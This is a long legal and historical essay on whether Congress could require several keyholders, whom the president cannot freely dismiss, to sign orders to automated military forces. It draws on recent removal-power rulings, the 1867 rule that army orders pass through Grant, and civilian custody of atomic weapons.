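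Together, the two rulings indicate fairly clearly that a court can keep a keyholder in office for the whole lawsuit if the removal protection is plainly valid and the president skips the required steps. If the protection is constitutionally doubtful, the keyholder will probably be out of office within days or months and stay out until the case is over.

### The four dissenters

Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed with nearly every step. He thought apparent mortgage fraud was an adequate cause, and he found nothing in the statute about notice or a hearing. He dismissed the rule from the 1901 and 1903 cases as a single line that had not affected their outcomes. The officers in both cases lost because neither had a fixed term. He would also have held the removal protection unconstitutional.

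His best argument was that courts could not block a removal by injunction. In the 1880s and 1890s the Supreme Court had held broadly that courts of equity have no jurisdiction over the removal of public officers, and in 1974 it described those cases as barring temporary orders as well as final ones. He added that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer. The majority answered that the older plaintiffs had wanted a final ruling on their right to office. That is a reasonable reading of the early cases, but it fits the 1974 description less well. A future Court could rely on these precedents if it wanted to end such injunctions.

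Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected mainly to how much the Court had decided. The case was 21 days old when it reached the Court, and the record did not include the mortgage documents. He would have issued a brief ruling in autumn 2025 rejecting the trial judge's two grounds. In his view, conduct before taking office can be cause for removal, and the constitutional guarantee of due process did not apply because a public office is not the officeholder's property. Instead the Court took more than 280 days, during which the lower courts did nothing. The delay helped Cook because she was still in office, but it would have hurt an official who had already been removed.

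Justice Amy Coney Barrett also thought the Court had decided too much, and she saw a mismatch between its reasoning and its result. The trial judge had barred Cook's removal on "the grounds stated" in Trump's letter. Read literally, the order barred Trump from firing her for mortgage fraud even after a full hearing. The majority answered in a footnote that the order blocked only that letter and did not stop him "from trying again".

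### The second attempt to remove Cook

Trump took up that invitation in October 2026, when the White House set up a three-person "committee of inquiry" to consider whether there was cause to fire Cook. Roberts's opinion had cited a removal hearing under President Taft, held before a panel of the same name, as more formal than the law requires.

All three members of the panel depend on Trump's favour. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) lists them as Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. Cook's lawyers called the panel "demonstrably biased" but did not at first rule out her appearing, according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026).

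The White House first wanted Fed Governor Lisa Cook to appear on 6 November. That day, both sides together asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). The administration then set a hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). On 17 November her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, released a letter refusing to take part in what he called a façade for a decision already made. ABC News reported that officials have threatened to proceed without her and hold her absence against her.

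Her refusal carries some risk. The Supreme Court required notice and a chance to respond, but it did not list a neutral panel among the minimum requirements. If the committee recommends dismissal and Trump fires her again, her main argument may have to be that a disputed mortgage form from 2021 does not meet the "substantial threshold". No court has yet ruled on that question under the new test. Still, by early December 2026 she had kept doing her job for more than fifteen months after the president announced her firing, and a keyholder who could refuse to sign for that long would be a real obstacle.

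### Generals, admirals and military lawyers

The dismissed military officers had much weaker legal grounds for challenging their removal. The first was Admiral Linda Fagan, head of the Coast Guard, who lost her post within a day of Trump's inauguration. The Department of Homeland Security cited failures on border security and recruitment and an excessive focus on diversity programmes.

On 21 February 2025 Trump removed General Charles Q. Brown Jr. as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, less than halfway through a four-year term. Trump thanked him publicly and gave no reason. Hegseth later said Brown was an honourable man but not the right one for the moment. On the evening of Brown's removal, Hegseth announced that he was also replacing Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the chief of naval operations, and General James Slife, the Air Force's second-ranking officer.

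In April 2025 General Timothy Haugh was dismissed as head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command without a public explanation. In August Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, officially because of a loss of confidence. The agency had produced an early assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. In April 2026 Hegseth had the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, retire immediately, and the vice chief became acting chief.

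No court reinstated any of these officers, and it is hard to see on what basis one could have. The chairman and the service chiefs have four-year terms but by statute serve at the president's pleasure. The Supreme Court explained in *Cook* that without protection from removal, a term of years only limits how long an officer may serve and gives the officer no right to notice or a hearing. These officers lost their assignments, which is different from being expelled from the armed forces.

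If the chairman had held a command key when Trump removed Brown, the president could have had his own choice of keyholder seven weeks later, with the Senate's consent. The vice chairman, Admiral Christopher Grady, filled in at once. Trump nominated Dan Caine, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had held none of the senior posts that the law normally requires of a chairman. The law lets the president waive that requirement, and Trump did. Five former defense secretaries, including James Mattis, called the dismissals reckless and urged the Senate not to confirm Caine. The Senate confirmed him on 11 April.

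The February announcement also covered the judge advocates general, the services' most senior lawyers. Hegseth removed those of the Army and the Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy, where someone already held the post temporarily. He said he did not want them to be roadblocks to the commander in chief's orders. Federal law forbids Defense Department officials from interfering with these lawyers' ability to give independent legal advice to the leaders of their services, but it does not require cause to replace them. A military keyholder who doubted that an order was lawful would probably turn first to one of these lawyers, and the president can replace both the keyholder and the lawyer.

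## Could Congress protect a military keyholder from dismissal?

Congress probably cannot protect most of the likely keyholders from dismissal, and it probably could not have done so before 2026 either, because even *Humphrey's Executor* let the president dismiss "purely executive" officers at will. An official who helps decide whether armed units move is about as executive as an official can be. If Congress had made an assistant secretary of defense a keyholder in 2020 and limited the grounds for dismissal, the president could probably have fired that person anyway.

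*Trump v. Slaughter* ruled out a more promising argument, that a bipartisan board of keyholders was an expert commission like the Federal Trade Commission of 1935. But the U.S. Supreme Court left open several exceptions to at-will removal, and Congress could try to fit a keyholder into one of them.

### The Federal Reserve's history

The Federal Reserve has the most secure exception, which rests on history. According to the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Cook*, Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, and George Washington feared a mutiny. To limit its own power over money, Congress created the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private stockholders. The First Bank of the United States followed in 1791 with a similar structure, because Alexander Hamilton thought people would suspect a publicly directed bank of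 political manipulation. The president could appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816.

Chief Justice Roberts concluded that the founders had deliberately kept monetary policy away from presidents, and that the Federal Reserve continues their practice. Justice Thomas objected that the early banks held no sovereign power. They did not regulate other banks or rescue them in a crisis, and the Federal Reserve's designers modeled it on Germany's Reichsbank. Roberts accepted that the modern institution is more powerful but thought that a tradition could grow along with the economy. This is a generous reading of history, and the majority did not give the trade commission an equally generous one. The Congressional Research Service noted that Justice Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

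Congress might try to use the exception by giving a key share to a Federal Reserve governor, who is already protected from removal. That looks hopeless, because the majority in *Cook* declined, in a footnote, to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and commanding armed drones has nothing to do with monetary policy.

The reasoning may still help a keyholder. The Congressional Research Service infers from the two decisions that the Court might accept protection from dismissal for other officials if the founding era offers a precedent for their independence. A keyholder's lawyers would therefore look for someone in the 1780s or 1790s who held military authority that the president did not control.

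### A judge's certificate in 1794

The obvious historical precedents for protecting a military keyholder from dismissal are weak. Committees of the Continental Congress helped to run the Revolutionary War before there was a president, but the majority in *Slaughter* used them as an example of what the framers wanted to escape, quoting Washington's wartime complaint about the committees' "vital and inherent Principle of Delay". When the First Congress set up the War Department in 1789, it assumed that the president could remove the secretary.

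The Militia Act of 1792 is a much better precedent. The Constitution lets Congress decide when the federal government may call out the militia, the part-time forces of the states. Under the Act, a president facing resistance to federal law could call out the militia only after a federal judge had notified him that the resistance was too strong for the courts and marshals. When western Pennsylvania rose against the whiskey tax in 1794, Washington's administration gave its evidence to Supreme Court Justice James Wilson. Wilson gave Washington that notice on 4 August, and Washington then called out some 13,000 men.

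Wilson held something very like a command key, and Washington could not fire him. A Congress full of founders set the precedent, and the first president complied with it. But Congress dropped the judge's role in 1795, and the act covered only the militia. A president repelling an invasion needed no certificate. Wilson also certified only a fact, not whether sending troops was wise. The act would therefore support requiring a second signature far better for an order to send automated units into an American city than for an order to fight abroad.

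### The naval cadet who would not leave

The exception for inferior officers comes from a military case, the Supreme Court's *United States v. Perkins* (1886). Perkins was a cadet-engineer who had graduated from the Naval Academy in 1881. Two years later the navy secretary honourably discharged him with a year's pay, writing that the Navy had no vacancy for him. Perkins refused the money, insisted he was still in the Navy and sued for $100, his salary for the next two months.

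In 1866 Congress provided that no military or naval officer could "be dismissed from service" in peacetime without a court-martial. The government argued that a cadet-engineer was not an officer, and that in any case the rule invaded the executive's constitutional power. The Supreme Court agreed with the lower court, adopting its answers that the cadet was an officer and that a department head has no constitutional right to appoint anyone. If Congress lets a department head appoint inferior officers, it can also restrict how he dismisses them. The cadet was therefore still in the Navy and got his $100.

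*Perkins* is still good law. The Congressional Research Service points out that civil service job protections rest largely on the Court's 19th-century opinions, which gives the Court a practical reason to leave the case alone. But *Perkins* does little to protect a senior military keyholder. The Court expressly did not decide whether Congress may protect officers whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, which is how all generals and admirals are appointed today. The rule it upheld also restrained a navy secretary, and a president might claim a dismissal power that the secretary lacked.

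Section 1161 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the modern version of the 1866 rule, allows a commissioned officer to be dismissed only by sentence of a general court-martial, in commutation of such a sentence, or, in time of war, by order of the president. In military law, "dismissal" means expelling an officer from the armed forces, roughly the officer's equivalent of a dishonourable discharge. Section 1161 does not restrict relieving an officer of a particular post, so it gives less for-cause protection than its wording suggests.

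A general who loses a post is still a general. Three- and four-star ranks normally come with the job, however, and an officer who gets no other job at that level usually retires. The statute therefore did not help the commanders whom President Trump removed in 2025.

In *Keyes v. United States* (1883), the Supreme Court held that the 1866 rule protecting officers from dismissal had not taken away the president's power to remove an army officer by appointing a successor with the Senate's consent.

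Congress could instead create a junior post, such as a civilian release officer whom the defense secretary appoints and may dismiss only for misconduct. The post would have narrow duties, as the exception requires. But an inferior officer also needs a superior. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court considered patent judges whom the commerce secretary had appointed and whose decisions nobody else in the executive branch could review. It held that inferior officers could not have such final authority, and it fixed this by letting the head of the patent office overrule them. If a court applied the same remedy to a release officer, a superior could overrule the officer's refusal, so the officer's share would no longer restrain anyone.

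The release officer's lawyers could answer that one refusal in a 3-of-5 scheme doesn't decide the outcome, because three other people can still sign. That argument is decent if at least three of the other four are willing to sign, but it fails if they split two against two, because the release officer's signature then decides it.

### Judges of specialized courts

In *Slaughter* the Court did not extend its ruling to the judges of specialized courts, who lack life tenure. One such court is the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which reviews courts-martial. Its five civilian judges serve 15-year terms, and by statute the president may remove them only for neglect of duty, misconduct or disability, after notice and a hearing. Congress could give key shares to these judges.

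Judges' protection from dismissal might not cover their work as keyholders. The U.S. Supreme Court majority explained in a footnote that Congress can protect justices of the peace in the District of Columbia because they use the District's judicial power and not the president's power. That explanation does not apply to a judge who helps to authorize an attack, because the judge is not deciding a case between two parties. A court might well let the president take away the judge's share of the key while leaving the judge's tenure on the bench intact.

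Congress could make the keyholder's work more like judging by having the keyholder decide only whether an order meets conditions set out in a statute. The statute might require, for example, that a governor has asked for help or that rioters have closed the courts. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor relied on what James Madison said about the comptroller of the Treasury, whose duties were partly judicial. Roberts answered that Madison's proposal gave the comptroller a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". Roberts has the better reading of the proposal, so Madison is weak support for a protected keyholder. Still, a tribunal that only ruled on legality would be easier to defend than the trade commission was, because it would not also write rules and bring lawsuits.

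### Keyholders from outside the executive branch

Another approach is to choose keyholders who do not work for the president. Two older decisions, both cited in *Slaughter*, prevent Congress from choosing people it controls.

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned the Federal Election Commission, where congressional leaders had picked four of the six voting members. The Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must be an officer, and that only the president, a court or a department head can appoint officers. Congress's own appointees may gather information for it but may not enforce the law. Consenting to the use of armed force is surely significant authority.

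*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a deficit law that let the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, determine spending cuts that the president then had to make. Congress had kept the power to remove the comptroller general. The Court ruled that Congress may remove an official who carries out the laws only through impeachment. Congress therefore cannot avoid the president's removal power by reserving that power for itself.

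A member of Congress would be an even worse choice, since the Constitution bars members from holding any other federal office. Congress once tried to keep a veto without creating offices, by setting up a board of nine of its members who could reject decisions about Washington's two main airports. The Supreme Court struck the board down in 1991. If members of Congress may not veto an airport's plans, the speaker of the House, one of the seven keyholders in the earlier example, very probably may not veto an order to armed forces.

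State governors are a more interesting possibility as keyholders because the president cannot dismiss them. Federal law already requires a governor's consent before the Pentagon can order that state's National Guard to some kinds of training and voluntary duty. But the Guard is partly a state force, and states have much less say over purely federal units. The Insurrection Act requires a request from a state's legislature or governor before the president sends troops to put down a revolt against that state's government, but other sections let him send them without any request. The Court might also object on principle. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), a case about local police checking the backgrounds of gun buyers, it objected that Congress was handing the execution of federal law to people the president could not effectively control.

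### The chief justice's seat

Congress could also attach a share to an existing office outside the president's control, much as it put the chief justice and the vice president on the Sinking Fund Commission in 1790. It also put the chief justice on the Mint Board. The two sides in *Slaughter* disagreed about what power a president had over these members.

Roberts conceded that no president could fire the chief justice as chief justice, but he thought a president could have removed him from the commission, which was part of the executive branch. Sotomayor replied that there is no evidence this ever happened, and that if it had, the commission would have been a member short, because the president cannot appoint a second chief justice. The U.S. Supreme Court majority saw no constitutional problem in an empty seat. Roberts reasoned that a president who keeps such members is responsible for what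 they do, and that one who removes them is responsible for what the remaining members do.

The justices were arguing about accountability, but they agree that the president cannot fill the seat, and that is what matters for a key system. Suppose the president, the defense secretary, the attorney general, the vice president and the chief justice each hold one share, and an order requires four. The president can get three signatures, his own and those of the two cabinet members, whom he can replace if necessary. If he ousts the chief justice, he still has three and now depends entirely on the vice president. If he ousts both, only three shares remain and nobody can give an order. Dismissing an attorney general may gain him a signature because he can choose the replacement, which he cannot do after ousting a chief justice.

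This works only if the threshold stays at four when a seat is empty and no central issuer will make a spare share for someone else. If both conditions hold, Roberts's view of removal barely weakens the arrangement.

Whether a judge may serve as a keyholder is a harder question. The Constitution does not bar judges from holding other offices, and in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989) the Court let them serve on the commission that writes sentencing guidelines. But the Court stressed that sentencing is close to judges' ordinary work, and it warned against assignments that would damage the judiciary's integrity. Deciding whether to deploy armed machines is very different from sentencing. A chief justice who had signed such an order would also have to recuse themselves from any case about it.

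The vice president raises fewer legal difficulties because voters elected him and only Congress can remove him from office. He usually owes his place on the ticket to the president, so his share would matter only in a serious break between them, like the one in January 2021, when Mike Pence refused Trump's demand that he block the counting of electoral votes.

### What the commander-in-chief clause adds

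Congress would have more difficulty protecting a military keyholder from dismissal than a trade commissioner, because Article II makes the president commander in chief. Even if the Supreme Court let Congress protect a keyholder's job, it might still hold that Congress cannot require anyone other than the president to sign a military order before it takes effect.

Hamilton gave the classic defense of undivided command in *Federalist* No. 74. He wrote that directing a war calls above all for "those qualities which distinguish the exercise of power by a single hand". He added that most states that made their governors act with a council still gave military authority to the governor alone. This counts against split keys, which resemble those councils.

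Congress also has the power to declare war, raise and pay for armies, and make rules for their "Government and Regulation". Lawyers usually analyze conflicts between these powers and the president's using a method from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman, who had seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike.

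In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. It is at its "lowest ebb" when he defies a statute, and he can then win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. A president would be in this last position if he ordered automated forces into action without the signatures a statute required.

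Jackson thought that Congress's rules for the armed forces might "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions". Sotomayor pointed out that his only example of a president whose power was at its lowest ebb was *Humphrey's Executor*. That example is now gone, but his method survives. The majority in *Slaughter* cited *Youngstown* to show that the president is "not all powerful".

The most thorough historical work on Jackson's last category is *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008) by the law professors David Barron and Martin Lederman. They found that Congress had regulated the use of troops since the founding, and that presidents seldom claimed a right to ignore such laws until the mid-20th century. *Little v. Barreme* (1804) fits their account. Congress had let the Navy seize American ships sailing to French ports, and the administration told its captains to seize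 ships sailing from French ports too. The Supreme Court held a captain who followed that order personally liable.

Congress can forbid many things a president might order, but Barron and Lederman make an exception for the chain of command. They think Congress probably cannot give supreme command to someone the president does not control. An ordinary threshold scheme may do that. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three keyholders can issue a valid order, and the president need not be one of them. Three officials could therefore send the forces into battle against his wishes, which the Constitution almost certainly does not allow.

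Engineers can fix this by first splitting the key into two parts, both of which are required. With the earlier secret of 7 and numbers that wrap round at 17, the president holds 15 and the other keyholders jointly hold 9, because 15 + 9 = 24 and 24 − 17 = 7. The others then divide the 9 by Shamir's method so that, for example, any two of four can supply it. Nobody can give an order without the president, so the others can only withhold consent.

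The constitutional dispute would then be about whether holding a veto means sharing in command. Supporters could compare the veto with Justice Wilson's certificate, which the law required before the president could act. They could also point out that Congress does not have to provide automated forces at all. In *Fleming v. Page* (1850) the Court described the president as directing forces "placed by law at his command", and Congress could place these forces at his command only for orders that carry a second signature.

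Opponents would answer that Congress's power to refuse to build a navy does not let it build one and appoint someone to supervise the commander in chief. They would also distinguish a keyholder's veto from an ordinary statutory limit, because Congress sets a limit in advance and for everyone, while a keyholder judges each order as it comes, much as a commander does. This objection is strong if the keyholder may refuse for any reason, but much weaker if the keyholder may refuse only when a statutory condition has not been met.

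### Should a president be able to dismiss a keyholder?

There is a serious case for letting the president dismiss a military keyholder. In November 1862 Abraham Lincoln removed General George McClellan, who had let a retreating Confederate army get away and then waited weeks before following it. McClellan's failure to move resembles a keyholder's refusal to sign, and few people think Lincoln should have had to prove neglect of duty at a hearing before removing him.

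Officers a president cannot dismiss may also become a danger themselves. Chile's 1980 constitution, written under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, kept later presidents from freely removing the heads of the armed forces. This restriction, which was supposed to keep politics out of the army, kept Pinochet in command of it until 1998, after he gave up the presidency in 1990. Chile's presidents regained the power to dismiss the commanders only in 2005.

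But unlike McClellan and Pinochet, a keyholder commands no troops, so a protected keyholder cannot threaten a government with tanks or start a war. If the president needs any two of four other signatures, it would take three refusals to stop him, so one stubborn or corrupt keyholder could not do it. Even if enough keyholders refused, the president would lose only the automated units and would still have his human soldiers. This last point holds today, but it weakens as the armed forces automate, and people propose split keys for a military that is widely automated.

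The harm from a wrong refusal depends mainly on the order. If missiles or enemy drones are on their way, thousands of people may die because a keyholder hesitates, so there is a very strong case for letting the president overrule or replace that person. If the order would send automated units against a crowd in an American city, a wrong refusal usually leaves police and human soldiers to deal with the crowd instead. Congress could therefore require the second signature only for operations at home and exempt defense against an attack, much as the Militia Act of 1792 did. Congress would also do better to give shares of the key to people the president cannot replace, such as judges, than to write for-cause protection for officials he can replace.

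## Two precedents: the army in 1867 and atomic weapons in 1947

At least twice, Congress has limited the president's direct control of military force by giving a role to officials he could not freely dismiss. In 1867 it required his military orders to pass through a general whom he could not remove without the Senate's consent. From 1947 a civilian commission, whose members he could remove only for cause, kept the country's atomic bombs. Each arrangement gave an official part of what a keyholder would need, though neither was a split key.

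### All orders through General Grant

Andrew Johnson became president in April 1865, after Abraham Lincoln's assassination, and soon fell out with the Republicans who controlled Congress over how to rebuild the defeated South. They wanted the army to protect freed slaves there, but Johnson, its commander in chief, wanted milder terms for the former rebels. George Boutwell, a Republican congressman, later recalled that Johnson's secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, warned him in December 1866 that Johnson had sent army officers orders that neither Stanton nor General Ulysses Grant knew about. Stanton dictated a remedy, and Republicans added it to the army's annual funding bill.

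Congress put the remedy in section 2 of *An Act making Appropriations for the Support of the Army*, approved on 2 March 1867. All orders "relating to military operations" from the president or the secretary of war had to go through the General of the Army, the post Grant held, or through the next in rank if the general was unable to act. Nobody could remove or suspend the general, relieve him from command or assign him to duty outside Washington without the Senate's prior approval, unless he asked for it. (Johnson had tried to send Grant on a mission to Mexico a few months earlier, and Grant had refused.) An order that bypassed the general was "null and void", and an officer who knowingly passed it on or obeyed it faced two to twenty years in prison.

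Another section of the same act disbanded the militias of nine Southern states and barred them from re-forming without Congress's permission. A law on command keys might need a similar provision covering other forces, because a president who cannot get the signatures to activate one force may turn to another that doesn't require them.

Osborne points out in *The 39th Congress restricts the ability of the White House to dismiss* that Johnson could not risk vetoing the army's funding. Johnson signed the bill and attached a protest that section 2 virtually deprived him of his functions as commander in chief.

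Many Republicans already thought that Congress could regulate those functions. In an 1862 debate about seizing rebel property, which Barron and Lederman describe, Senator Orville Browning argued that Congress could not order such seizures, just as it could not direct the army's movements. Only one other senator seems to have supported him. Jacob Howard of Michigan replied that Congress had plainly controlled George Washington during the Revolution, even though Washington was called commander in chief. Browning answered that Congress had done this so badly that the framers took the power away.

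The 1867 rule was harder to defend than the seizure law. It stopped the president from giving orders to his own officers except through a man he could not replace, though it did not tell him what to do with the army. Contrary to the rule, King (1960), a colonel in the army's legal branch, argues in his legal history *The Command of the Army* that the president may lawfully give any military order himself, by voice or in writing, and that the General of the Army could not constitutionally command the army at all.

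### What Grant did with the rule

The army treated the rule as binding. It issued section 2 to the troops as a general order, and officers took legal advice about it. On 22 February 1868, during the crisis over Stanton's job, Johnson sent for General William Emory, who commanded the troops around Washington. According to the ninth article of impeachment, reproduced in the National Park Service's *Article IX*, Johnson told him that the rule was unconstitutional, hoping Emory would take orders directly from him. Emory testified at the trial that he had told Johnson the army was united on the question. A lawyer had advised him that officers must follow the general order whether or not the law behind it was constitutional.

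The most useful lesson for anybody designing a command key is that the rule restrained Johnson through the officers below Grant. They would not act without an order from Grant, and the threat of prison gave them a good reason not to. In an automated force, a signature check would replace those officers. A president could not persuade it that the law is invalid, so in that respect it would be the better safeguard. But it would also accept any order with a valid signature, without the judgment that Emory could apply to Johnson's request.

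Grant used his position cautiously. In June 1867 the attorney general issued an opinion that narrowed the army's powers in the South, and the administration circulated it to the commanders there. Grant told one of them, General John Pope, that the opinion did not have the force of an order and that Pope should apply his own reading of the law until he received an order. But in August Johnson ordered the removal of General Philip Sheridan, who commanded in Louisiana and Texas. Grant objected in writing, then issued the order when Johnson insisted.

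It is therefore unclear whether the rule gave Grant a veto. The text made him the channel for orders and did not mention a right to refuse them. Still, he would have had a veto in practice if he had withheld an order, because Johnson could not have replaced him without the Senate's approval and no officer could safely have obeyed the same order if it came by another route. Johnson might have argued that a general who would not pass on orders was "unable" to, so that they could go through the next in rank, William Sherman. Lawyers now have much the same argument about whether a fired official is "unable" to serve. Grant seems never to have openly withheld an order, so the question did not arise, and no court ruled on the rule.

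Congress repealed the section after Johnson left office, when Grant was president. It had written the rule because it distrusted Johnson and trusted Grant, and it no longer needed the rule. A key system would have to last through many presidents and keyholders, including some its designers would have disliked.

### Stanton keeps his office

On the same day in March 1867, Congress overrode Johnson's veto of the Tenure of Office Act. That law required the Senate's consent to dismiss department heads and kept certain other officials in place until the Senate had confirmed a replacement, according to Teaching American History's *Annual Message to Congress (1867)*. The second rule is relevant to key shares because it stops a president from replacing a confirmed official with an acting one.

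The cabinet provision was a late compromise, and Congress drafted it badly. According to Edmund Ross's *History of the Impeachment of Andrew Johnson* (1896), secretaries were to hold office during the term "of the president by whom they may have been appointed" and for one month afterwards, subject to removal with the Senate's consent. But Lincoln had appointed Stanton, in 1862. Johnson's lawyers argued that Lincoln's term had ended with his death, so the law no longer protected Stanton. Johnson's accusers answered that he was serving out Lincoln's term.

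Johnson first tried to follow the act's procedure. On 12 August 1867, while the Senate was in recess, he suspended Stanton and made Grant acting secretary of war, as he later reported to the Senate in a message that Famous Trials reproduces. For the next five months, Grant held both offices through which the president normally commanded the army. If each office had come with a key share, Grant would have held two. A statute on command keys would have to address this, since a president can reduce the number of people he must persuade by giving a willing official a second office.

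In January 1868 the Senate refused to approve the suspension. Grant gave the office back, to Johnson's fury, and Stanton returned to his desk.

On 21 February Johnson dismissed Stanton outright. In a letter, also in the Famous Trials collection, he told Stanton that his functions ended on receipt and ordered him to hand over all "public property now in your custody" to Lorenzo Thomas, the army's adjutant general. Thomas arrived with a letter appointing him acting secretary, but Stanton refused to leave. According to a witness's testimony in Famous Trials' *Witnesses for the Managers*, Stanton ordered Thomas back to his usual work. Thomas replied that he was now the secretary and would obey only the president. Stanton said that Thomas could stand there if he pleased but could not act as secretary.

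Stanton lived in the War Department for about three months, controlling its rooms and files. Grant, who commanded the soldiers guarding the building, supported him. A dismissed official today could hardly hold out that way, so the nearest modern equivalent to Stanton's physical control is a share of a command key that only its holder can unlock.

Stanton's refusal to leave office kept Thomas from getting control of the department and gave Congress time to act. It probably did not stop any military order, since Johnson could still send orders through Grant without a secretary of war.

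### Impeachment and acquittal

The House impeached Johnson on 24 February 1868, three days after he dismissed Stanton. Most of the eleven articles were about the dismissal. The second article charged him with appointing Thomas when there was no vacancy, according to the National Park Service text. The ninth was about his conversation with Emory.

In May the Senate voted 35 to 19 to convict on each of three articles, one vote short of the required two-thirds, and then ended the trial. It never voted on the ninth article, so even the impeachment trial produced no decision on the rule about military orders. The acquittal also did not settle whether the Tenure of Office Act was constitutional. Some senators who voted to acquit thought the act did not cover Stanton, and others did not want to remove a president over a dispute about what a law meant. Stanton left his office the day the trial ended.

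Congress weakened the act in 1869 and repealed it in 1887. The Supreme Court did not address its validity until *Myers* in 1926, when it declared the act invalid to the extent that it had stopped presidents from removing officers they had appointed with the Senate's consent. The Court also described the rule about Grant as another product of the same quarrel, but did not decide whether that rule was valid.

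That delay of almost sixty years supports two opposite conclusions. An unconstitutional protection can work as long as the people around the president treat it as law, and in 1868 many of them did. But a large hostile majority in Congress and a popular general held Johnson back. A keyholder protected by the same statute, but under a Congress friendly to the president, would probably have lost the job within a day.

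### A commission that kept the bombs

After the Second World War, Congress had to decide who would control atomic weapons, which the army had built. An early bill would have let serving officers help run the new atomic agency. Scientists campaigned against it, and Congress chose civilian control instead.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. He could remove them for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the same wording that had applied to William Humphrey at the Federal Trade Commission. The act also required "all atomic weapons and parts thereof" to be transferred to the commission. From the start of 1947, then, officials with for-cause protection had legal custody of U.S. atomic weapons.

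But section 6 provided that the president "from time to time may direct the Commission" to hand weapons over to the military for whatever purpose he thought national defense required. The act set no conditions on such an order and did not require the commissioners' agreement. The Defense Department's general counsel confirmed in April 1950 that the president could have bombs or their parts transferred, and that no law prevented the military from receiving them.

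According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, in the historian Alex Wellerstein's document archive The President and the Bomb, Section 6 covers custody, meaning who physically has the weapons, but the act did not deal with who could order their use. So the commissioners had no vote on whether to drop a bomb, and they could not lawfully withhold one from a president who wanted to give it to the Air Force.

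### The argument over custody

The military began asking for the bombs almost at once. The fullest account of the dispute is the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), part of the department that eventually won.

In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the armed forces with the commission, wrote that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, was unconvinced. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to look after.

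General Kenneth Nichols made the military's case on principle in a memorandum he drafted in 1948. He argued that authority should run directly from the commander in chief to the units that fight, and that where two masters control one function, "there is room for failure to act on an essential matter". He thought confusion about who was responsible for what would be enough to cause such a failure, even if everyone was loyal. This is probably still the best short argument against split command keys, at least for forces that may have to respond to an attack.

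President Truman sided with Lilienthal in July 1948, a month after the Soviet blockade of Berlin began. He publicly called custody of atomic weapons a "proper function of the civil authorities". In his reply to Defense Secretary James Forrestal, he cited public policy, the link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. According to the President and the Bomb archive, his administration also feared that the military would use the weapons too soon. Civilian custody gave Truman a check on his generals that summer, but he could end it whenever he liked.

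Even then, the commission relied heavily on the military to keep the bombs. At one storage site, it had eleven employees alongside about 500 military personnel, some 200 of whom provided the security. Soldiers and sailors inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision, and the commission had no plan for doing the work without them.

### How custody passed to the military

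Early atomic bombs had a removable nuclear core and could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. This let the government transfer custody in stages, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

| Date | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Truman lets the military keep bombs without cores in Britain, on Guam and on an aircraft carrier | Faster first strikes if the Korean War spread |
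| April 1951 | Truman orders the commission to hand over a small number of cores, which go to an Air Force unit on Guam | National defense |
| September 1952 | Truman approves military custody of weapons abroad and of as many at home as readiness requires | Flexibility and readiness |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower lets the military match cores to bombs on ships and at bases where no other country's consent is needed | Readiness |
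| December 1954 | Eisenhower approves storing weapons at operational bases in the United States | Readiness |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers the most powerful weapons at those bases and abroad | Shared custody slowed preparations |
| February 1967 | Lyndon Johnson transfers the finished weapons the commission still has | Duplicate staff; warning times of minutes |

Between 1950 and 1951, the arrangement abroad resembled a 2-of-2 scheme. The military had the bombs, the commission had the cores, and neither part worked alone, so a rogue air force commander on Guam could not have used the bombs he had. The arrangement offered no protection against the president, because he could order both sides to put the parts together.

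The commissioners' job protection gave them little say in the transfer of April 1951. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked Truman for some complete weapons, and he telephoned the White House. When Truman saw him on the afternoon of 6 April, the president had already decided to approve the request. Dean came away with the impression that Truman would consult the commission before using the weapons, though he had no obligation to. One commissioner thought the commission's custody was already "an empty concept".

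The commission came closest to holding a real key in 1955. Eisenhower left weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, in its custody even when they were at military bases. Nobody could insert a core into one unless the commission's custodian was present and approved. The Joint Chiefs complained within months that this slowed their units. The custodians also had to rely on military communications to hear from their own agency.

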